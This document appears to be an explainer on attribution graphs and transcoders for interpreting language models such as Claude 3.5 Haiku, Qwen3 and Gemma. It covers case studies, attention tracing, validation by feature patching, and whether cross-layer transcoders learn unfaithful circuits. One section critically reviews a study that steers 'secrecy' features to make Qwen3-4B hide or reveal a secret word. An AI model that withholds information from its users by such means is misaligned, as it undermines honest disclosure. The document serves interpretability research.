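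Other features, which indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym begins with N, also have positive edges to the answer. Some word features have direct edges to the answer too. These edges represent information that attention carries there without passing it through another transcoder feature.

The published diagram is much simpler than the graph behind it. Pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, three features active on the word "Digital" respond to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's first letter matters here and all three connect to the same later features. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

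Features often have to be grouped because individual features can be very specific. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A label such as "say during" therefore describes a group of features chosen for one prompt, not a single unit that the model always uses to produce the word. The researchers also left out parts of the graph that they considered necessary but uninteresting, and they did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain on their own.

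### What the graph leaves out

The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, even though the model has to match it to the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the attention heads attend. The graph can't show this because it treats the attention weights as fixed. It shows what information the heads move, but not why they move it from one token rather than another.

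On some prompts, this is the most important part of the computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows an edge from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the answer, but not that the model picked out that name because it had followed "Aunt" earlier. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model chose that option.

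Error nodes can also hide a mechanism. Haiku refused a heavily misspelled, randomly capitalised request to write malware. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graph also shows only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be decisive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and places can suppress them. An answer about a familiar person may depend on this suppression, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues can find them by comparing prompts about a known name and an invented one, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", but they must already suspect this kind of mechanism to know which prompts to compare.

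Finally, each graph describes only one prompt. The products of decoder and encoder vectors are the same for every prompt, but they don't provide a reliable general map because many of them connect features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues checked about 150 million tokens of text, a significant proportion of even the largest positive connections joined features that had never been active at the same time. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together makes the map easier to interpret, but it misses features that consistently prevent each other from activating.

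A set of features may also fail to show how the model organises related inputs. According to Lindsey and colleagues, other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition contain separate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These features can describe individual sums correctly, but they do not recover the geometry that connects them.

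### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain where heads attend. A head's attention weights are the softmax of its scores for pairs of positions. If x is the residual stream at the position that receives the information and y is the stream at the position it might come from, the score is, leaving aside scaling and position encoding,

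score = xᵀWy,

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers use sparse autoencoders to write x as a sum of features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and y as a sum of features gⱼ with activations bⱼ. The score then becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀWgⱼ),

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3.

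This explains a head's score, but we also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. In a transcoder graph, information can pass from one feature to another through many different sequences of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes through five layers, even ignoring the choice of intermediate tokens.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by using residual-stream autoencoders at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, which lets them calculate each head's share of an edge. But these edges pass through the original MLPs, which brings back the difficulty that transcoders were meant to solve, because the connections are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study. They also tried replacing attention layers with features and adding autoencoders to the attention outputs, but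 both accumulated larger errors across layers.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the new method showed the missing steps. Some heads copied information about "Aunt" onto the first "Sally". Their attention scores depended mainly on features for first names at "Sally" and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because features there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed these aunt-or-uncle features in the score calculations of selected heads, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally".

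For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to tokens with active "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for choosing an option. Error nodes hid some of the inputs to those features, so it remained partly unclear how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

Knowing which attention heads carry an edge can help explain an answer when the edge alone does not. For example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received much of their input from fairly similar features on the word "banana", so those edges did not explain the difference, but different heads carried them. One group of heads attended more strongly to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another did so when it did not. The model seemed to check directly whether the two concepts matched,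 rather than work out the correct colour and compare it with the one in the question. The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

Explaining a token's attention score doesn't fully explain how much attention the token receives, because the softmax also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a high score receives little attention if another token's score is much higher. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for all the tokens, but they have to look for the important comparisons by hand.

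Other researchers replace attention with sparse units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which approximates an attention layer using many more heads than the original. Each head writes along only one direction, and only a few are active at each token. The OpenMOSS group has combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Since April 2026, anyone can use the website Neuronpedia to generate graphs from such a model for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). For each attention unit, the site lists the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention score.

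Researchers can also analyse queries and keys without a dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into small, interpretable subspaces. Attention scores are high when the query and key align within these subspaces.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the total attribution required 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. These graphs are easier to read, but they describe the newly trained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

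### Open tools and dictionaries

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes the most widely available implementation, an open-source library that computes and prunes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change feature activations. The library finds all of a node's incoming edges with one backward pass through the frozen model. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set makes up 95% of the probability. It can also start from the difference between two logits, which allows direct comparison with patching studies that use the same metric.

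Training transcoders is the most compute-intensive step, so most users rely on existing ones. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI lists all of the following except the CLTs for Gemma 3.

| Model | Parameters | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Yes | Two sizes, 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Yes | None listed |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Yes | For the 270M and 1B models |
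| GPT-OSS | 20B | None listed | Yes |

The Gemma 3 transcoders are part of Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. According to Hugging Face's *gemma scope 2 4b it* page, Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) introduced a library that researchers can use to train their own CLTs. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers, on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Across GPT-2 and Llama, their CLTs explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs and had replacement scores of about 0.8, so error nodes still accounted for a substantial part of the computation.

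## How are the claims of an attribution graph tested on the original model?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is built to match the original model on one prompt. Because the match is built in, it doesn't show whether the two models would still agree if a feature changed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLPs it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to perturbations. To check it, they change features inside the original model and compare the results with the graph.

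### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Interventions are simple with a per-layer transcoder. To change the activation of a feature with decoder vector d from a to a′, we add (a′ − a)d to the output of its layer's MLP and let the model recompute everything afterwards. A cross-layer feature writes to many MLP outputs, and adding its change to each of them during an ordinary run can count the same effect twice.

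Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 1 to each of the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP copies the layer 2 MLP's output. Removing the feature should lower both outputs from 1 to 0, a total fall of 2. But subtracting 1 at layer 2 also lowers the layer 3 output to 0. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 takes its output to −1, so the total falls by 3.

Constrained patching avoids this by working out the changed outputs in advance.

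1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. Choose a range of layers and add the feature's change to the saved MLP output of each one.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the model recompute the later MLPs, with attention weights still fixed.

In the example, both outputs are now 1 − 1 = 0, as intended. However, someone has to choose where the range ends. A short range leaves out part of what the feature writes, while a range that covers the whole model fixes every MLP output in advance and so tests nothing.

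Iterative patching also includes knock-on effects within the range. After changing a feature in layer 1, the researchers recompute the transcoder features in layer 2, then those in layer 3, and so on, and insert the resulting residual stream into the original model at the end of the range. But the transcoder predicts these intermediate effects, and its errors accumulate with every step. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing particular connections.

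### Results that the method guarantees

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. Suppose that, in the graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a token. When we suppress A, B almost has to fall by the predicted amount if it reads from the residual stream within the patched range, because with attention fixed its input depends linearly on the outputs we edited. We learn more from checking whether C and the token's logit then fall too.

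In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku and described two ways that effects beyond the patched range can differ from the graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or a chain of indirect effects may not exist in the original model. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the patch doesn't fix in advance. Neither kind of result can show how a feature influences where heads attend, because the attention weights stay frozen throughout.

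### Sweeping the last patched layer

The choice of range can be informative, as with the acronym prompt from the previous section, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". Ameisen and colleagues first multiplied the activations of one feature group at a time by −1. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial letter, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features. Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG" at this strength, partly because that group contains one feature while "say D_" contains six, but it did have an effect at a strength of −5.

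To find where the "Analytics" features act, the researchers started the range at layer 1 and varied where it ended. A longer range covers more of what the features write, so the effect on "DAG" should grow at first. In the graph, however, most of their influence passes through the "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and beyond. Once the range includes those layers, their MLP outputs are fixed and can't respond to the loss of "Analytics". Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range approached the final layer.

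The plateau in such a sweep marks the depth by which the features have written most of what later features depend on. It doesn't show where the model computes the acronym, for the same reason that a peak in a residual-stream sweep doesn't.

In their case studies, the researchers generally used whichever last layer gave the largest effect. They acknowledge that this makes the validation coarse, since a graph in principle predicts the effect of changing any feature at any layer. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output, so they used negative multiples, and they suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. A JumpReLU feature is never negative in normal use, so negative values push the model outside its usual range, with the risks described in earlier sections.

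### Separate paths in recall and addition

Graphs often contain parallel paths, which can be tested by suppressing one and checking that this has little effect on the other. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group of features greatly reduced the logit of "basketball" but affected the other group much less.

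The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku has a path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. These paths include "lookup table" features, like the one for endings in 6 and 9 mentioned earlier. An intermediate step like this is unavoidable when features add up their inputs before applying a threshold. For example, a feature meant to detect every sum of 5 would receive one contribution from each number, so its total input over 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would equal its total over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If its input were above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also be above the threshold for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

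Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group of features in turn. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number also suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9 and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the features for the sum's approximate size mostly unaffected. Suppressing the approximate-size features of the inputs produced the opposite pattern.

The model's answers were harder to explain. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made it confidently answer 98 instead of 95. It may have kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such number patterns. The selective effects on the two paths are better evidence because they follow from the graph and don't require inventing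 an explanation for each answer.

### How closely does the substitute respond like the original?

Case studies test the connections that researchers found interesting. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, patching each feature's own layer and the next two. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the second feature. Part of this agreement is probably automatic, since direct effects within the patched layers are nearly guaranteed. In a separate test, a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

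The most demanding test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers disturbed both models in the same way at one token, for example by changing an earlier feature, and subtracted the undisturbed activations at each later layer. If u is the replacement model's response and v is the original's, they measured the cosine between them and the normalised error

‖u − v‖² / ‖v‖².

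One layer after the disturbance, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement model's response was roughly the right size but pointed about 37° away from the original's.

The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the response became less accurate gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales its residual stream after a disturbance and the replacement model doesn't. Both models also had frozen attention, so the test doesn't measure differences in where heads would attend.

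Connections that span a few layers are more trustworthy than long chains. The successful case studies are consistent with this because they usually changed whole groups of features by large amounts and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

A more specific test is to replace an intermediate step and predict the new answer. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model may partly rely on a memorised association.

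Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before intervening. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model's most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing "say a capital" instead led to completions that weren't capitals.

The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with features for other places, taken from similar prompts such as one about the state containing Oakland. In each case, they set the "Texas" features to −2 times their usual activation.

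| Features added | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence for an intermediate step that later computation can use, because general damage to the model wouldn't produce the correct capital five times. The "California" features might still promote "Sacramento" regardless of the question. Adding the same features while asking for something other than the capital would test this more directly. Features for places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

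The example is also a selected success. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Planning a rhyme

Claims about planning are harder to test because they concern words the model hasn't written yet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

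When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, 73% of 500 sampled lines ended in "green". Adding that feature at other tokens had no such effect. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the ending, as in "freeing it from the garden's green". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

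Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A probe that finds "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" doesn't establish backward planning, because the model could write "is" without representing the capital.

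### Choosing "a" or "an" in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the per-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues released with *circuit-tracer*. One task asked for the next word after a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right answer is "an" only because "accountant" should come next. All five models chose "a" for more than 80% of the examples that needed it, but only the 14B model did as well on "an", and the two smallest models always chose "a".

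In the graphs, features for the planned word fed into features for saying "a" or "an". To find planned-word features automatically, the researchers looked at the features active on the last token of the prompt. They kept a feature if it promoted the planned word or its beginning, or if at least five of the ten texts that activated it most contained the word.

They then set these features to zero on examples the model got right, and multiplied them by five on examples it got wrong. Where "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. This fits the idea that the model chooses "a" by default and needs the planned word mainly to override that default.

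Testing ablation only on examples the model got right, and amplification only on examples it got wrong, could bias both results towards the expected effect, since those examples leave more room for change in that direction. A comparison with randomly chosen features reduces this concern, because amplifying them didn't improve the answers, although ablating them occasionally made the answers worse. Amplifying the planning features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they have a weaker version of the mechanism. These models had far fewer active planning features on the examples with "an" that they got wrong.

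A simpler explanation is that the direction an "accountant" feature writes might happen to raise the logit of "an" with no intermediate step. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while freezing all the other features, which left only direct effects. Ablation now did less harm, and amplification made the answer worse as often as it made it better. Most of the useful effect therefore passes through other features, which is consistent with the graphs.

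The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second task, in which the model completes sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" because one dog remains. Planning features mattered here too, and the model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog left" as a single unit. Results were weaker on a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la". Together, the experiments are good evidence that Qwen-3 14B sometimes plans one word ahead.

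### Little backward planning in couplets

Longer plans were much rarer. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines of couplets and found that Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. The larger models write most of the second line without much planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings information about the rhyme forward.

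To test forward planning, the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The best models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given that they normally rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written with and without steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it finish each line. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so although steering had changed the earlier words, the changes did not clearly make the new rhyme more likely.

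In a few couplets, larger models did have features for a specific upcoming word. Adding such features while a model continued a children's story sometimes made it write a suitable phrase, such as "in the night", instead of just "night". This happened more often in larger models but was sensitive to steering strength. The results may differ from Haiku's because the models differ in ability, but the two studies also used different transcoders and tests.

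### Features for keeping a secret

Showing that features affect the output is less informative if they were selected for that effect. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They called a response deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. This measures whether the model follows an instruction to keep a secret, which it can do without lying.

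The researchers traced graphs from words such as "private" and "hidden", and kept features related to secrecy or negation if steering them reversed a response. Steering replaced a feature's activation x with x + 5x or x − 5x. The resulting list had 112 features. The researchers compared the ten that were active on the most prompts with 100 random groups of ten from the rest.

Negative steering of the top ten features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept the secret. Positive steering made it withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had kept the secret. Positive steering shouldn't cause more reveals if these features simply controlled the amount of deception. Steering could plausibly have produced at least part of the effect by disrupting the model, and the study tested only one steering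 strength.

The controls don't rule this out. They came from the same list of secrecy features, so they can't show whether unrelated features would have worked too. The comparison also favoured the top ten, which were chosen for being active most often, because multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero. The list of secrecy features also contains one of the top ten, a layer 8 feature, under three different names.

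Lim and colleagues then used the graph to pick out two central features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". Steering this pair negatively made the model reveal the word in all cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 pairs formed from the other eight features. Steering it positively did so in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. They report p < 0.001, but ranking first among 29 pairs can't give a p-value below about 0.03. The two features were also active on 95% and 86% of the prompts, more than most of the other features. The experiment shows that features related to secrecy can influence whether the model discloses a word, but it doesn't identify a mechanism for deception.

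### Finding what a factual edit changes

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use an intervention to choose the features. They edit a fact in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers, and compare the attribution graphs before and after. For example, changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome removed a feature for the Louvre and introduced features for ancient Rome and the papacy.

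They use the same cross-layer transcoder for both graphs so that the features correspond. For a feature with activation a before the edit and a′ after it, the normalised change is

δ = (a′ − a) / max(a, a′).

A δ of 1 means the feature has appeared, and −1 means it has disappeared. They rank features by |δ| times the change in their influence on the answer, using the old answer before the edit and the new one after it. This list is very long because, across 500 edits, about 94% of the features in the new graph counted as having appeared. An optional filter reduces that share to 14% by keeping only changes larger than nearly all of those on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

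To test the selection, Friedman and Song patched the top 5% of features into the unedited model on 24 edits. Patching in features that had appeared should raise the new answer's logit, and suppressing features that had disappeared should lower the old answer's logit. As a control, they patched the same number of features ranked only by influence. The table gives the changes in logits relative to the average over the vocabulary.

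| Features patched | New answer | New answer, filtered | Old answer | Old answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by Circuit-Diff | +9.98 | +8.16 | −42.4 | −24.8 |
| Highest influence | +5.90 | +4.94 | −41.3 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was clearly better than influence at finding features that promote the new answer, but for the old answer it was equal or worse. It did beat random features and features ranked by activation. The researchers took each result from the strength and last patched layer that worked best, so the effect sizes are upper estimates of what a typical patch would do.

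The formula helps explain why the rankings are often similar. A feature that appears only after the edit had no influence before it, and its |δ| is 1, so its score equals its influence after the edit. Any advantage over the ordinary influence ranking must then come from leaving out features that were already active.

These controls are stronger than those in the deception study because they compare the selected features with the most influential ones in the whole graph. They support using Circuit-Diff to find features related to an edit, but not to find where the model originally stored the fact. Some of the selected features recurred in up to 12 of 25 edits about unrelated facts, which suggests that they respond to how MEMIT edits the model. The edit also makes the transcoder less reliable. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, so error nodes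 obscure more of the computation that the researchers want to examine.

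## Do cross-layer transcoders place features in the right layers?

Error nodes mark where a transcoder fails to reproduce the model, but a graph without errors can also mislead if a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduces every MLP output correctly but from features in the wrong layer. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that CLTs are prone to this. A CLT feature can write directly to all later layers, so training may replace a multi-step computation with a one-step lookup that starts near the input. If feature A activates B and B activates C in the real model, the graph may show A activating C and leave out B. A researcher who used such a graph to locate a behaviour would place it too early in the model.

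### A two-step circuit becomes a lookup table

To know the correct answer in advance, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

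If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a and b are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same job for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

When both XORs are true, e + f + g + h is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 1 and i is 0. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so they can't interfere with one another.

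The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a layer 1 feature. It used eight features in layer 0 as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly to the output of layer 1. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero.

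One step is enough because the CLT only has to be right on 16 inputs. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such features add up to i on every input.

The original network needs the second step. If we remove the layer 1 neuron, nothing writes i. Breaking the connection between the layers can also make the answer wrong. For the input with a and c true and b and d false, e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If we erase e from the residual stream before layer 1 reads it, the sum falls to 1 and i falls to 0. The CLT's circuit has no connection from e to i, so it wrongly predicts that i will stay at 1. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) trained on the same network got this right. Its layer 1 features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was true.

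Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that training a CLT to match the MLP output at every layer, instead of only the model's final output, would make it more likely to learn the model's mechanism. In this network, the CLT matched the output of both layers exactly but still did not learn that mechanism.

### Why writing to more layers is cheap

Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty. For a feature with activation z, the penalty is proportional to tanh(c‖d‖z), where c is a constant and d is the vector made by joining the feature's decoder vectors for each layer. If a feature writes to nine layers with vectors of length 1, the length of d is √9 = 3. Writing equally strongly to N layers multiplies the length by only √N compared with writing to one. The tanh reduces the extra penalty further for strongly active features.

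The table compares the penalty for one feature that writes to nine layers with the penalty for nine features that each write to one layer. All the decoder vectors have length 1, and the values omit the overall coefficient λ.

| Active features | Weak activation (cz = 0.05) | Strong activation (cz = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, writing to one layer | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| One feature, writing to nine layers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
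| Nine features, writing to one layer each | 0.45 | 4.16 |

Letting an active early feature write to later layers therefore adds much less to the sparsity penalty than activating new features there. Some CLTs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active and needs no penalty on the decoder vectors. In those CLTs, an active feature can write to additional layers with no added penalty.

The size of the dictionary limits this kind of shortcut, but the penalty does not, because it applies only to active features. A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. If we extend the Boolean network from two XORs to ten, the two-layer circuit needs 21 neurons, while a lookup table needs 1,024 features just for the inputs whose answer is true. Only one of those 1,024 features would be active at a time, however. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that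 lookup tables may be infeasible for the more complicated functions in real models, which would force a CLT to represent the intermediate steps.

The Boolean example also doesn't show that the shortcut is always the sparsest solution. When the answer is true, the original network has three active neurons and the lookup table has only one active feature. But averaged over all 16 inputs, 1.25 of the original neurons are active, compared with about two of the CLT's features. The researchers standardised the activations before training, which may have changed which solution had the lowest penalty. The experiment is better evidence that training *can* learn a shortcut than that the sparsity penalty caused it.

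### Early features in real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the researchers tested two indirect predictions. If features in early layers perform computations that belong in later ones, more features should be active in early layers, and attribution graphs should depend more heavily on those early features.

To test the first prediction, they trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active per token. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. In the PLTs, every layer had a similar number. They trained the PLTs for all layers together, like the CLT, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

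For the second, they computed attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, using existing transcoders. They added up the positive edges from each layer's features to see how much of the support for the top answer came from each layer. With PLTs, the total grew roughly evenly from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that worked as intended would also shift features towards the input. It is meant to replace a chain of near-copies, such as the Copenhagen features above, with one feature in the layer where the chain begins. The graph then shows that layer as the source of everything the feature writes. Lange and colleagues point out that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to one that bypasses the computation in layers 1 to 9.

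Not every CLT concentrates its active features in layer 0, either. In the replications that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, one group found that the number of active features generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a peak in the middle of Qwen3-8B-Base. Their CLT had a budget of 360 active features per token, filled by the strongest features from all 36 layers. Layer 16 had the most, with an average of 14.4, while the last layer had 0.9. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features correlated strongly (0.85) with how hard each layer was to reconstruct when every layer had the same budget. A CLT trained with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed budget also peaked in layer 16.

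Some of the pattern in Qwen does match the theory. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although its output was easy to reconstruct, and the last layers received few although their outputs were not especially easy to reconstruct. Like Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues explain this by saying that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. Their method may encourage this, because it ranks features by activation times the joint length of their decoder vectors, so writing to more layers makes a feature more likely to be chosen.

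CLT features commonly write to many layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October 2026, measured the share of each feature's decoder norm that goes to layers after the one it reads from, in public CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. It generally found shares above 0.8 for features that don't align with one of the model's own neurons. In late layers, a distinct group of features that do align with neurons had shares of around 0.5. A feature with a high share could skip steps, but the share doesn't show that it does. High shares are also unsurprising in early features, which have many later layers to write to.

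Decoder norms can also be a poor guide to which layers matter to a feature. *fmxcoders* (2026) examined crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained jointly on several layers. Their decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, yet on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether each feature was active. This result doesn't carry over directly to CLTs, because each CLT feature reads from only one layer, while crosscoder features read from many.

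### Two accounts of the MIT License

The two kinds of transcoder conflict most clearly on the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this answer. One promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form, such as "edit" or "build". The first group receives input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and some input directly from the words of the licence. Lange and colleagues conclude from this graph that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

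The CLT graph also has a "say sell" feature and a feature that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these features get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost regardless of the text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in this graph. The graph suggests that the model recites the licence from memory without using general grammar.

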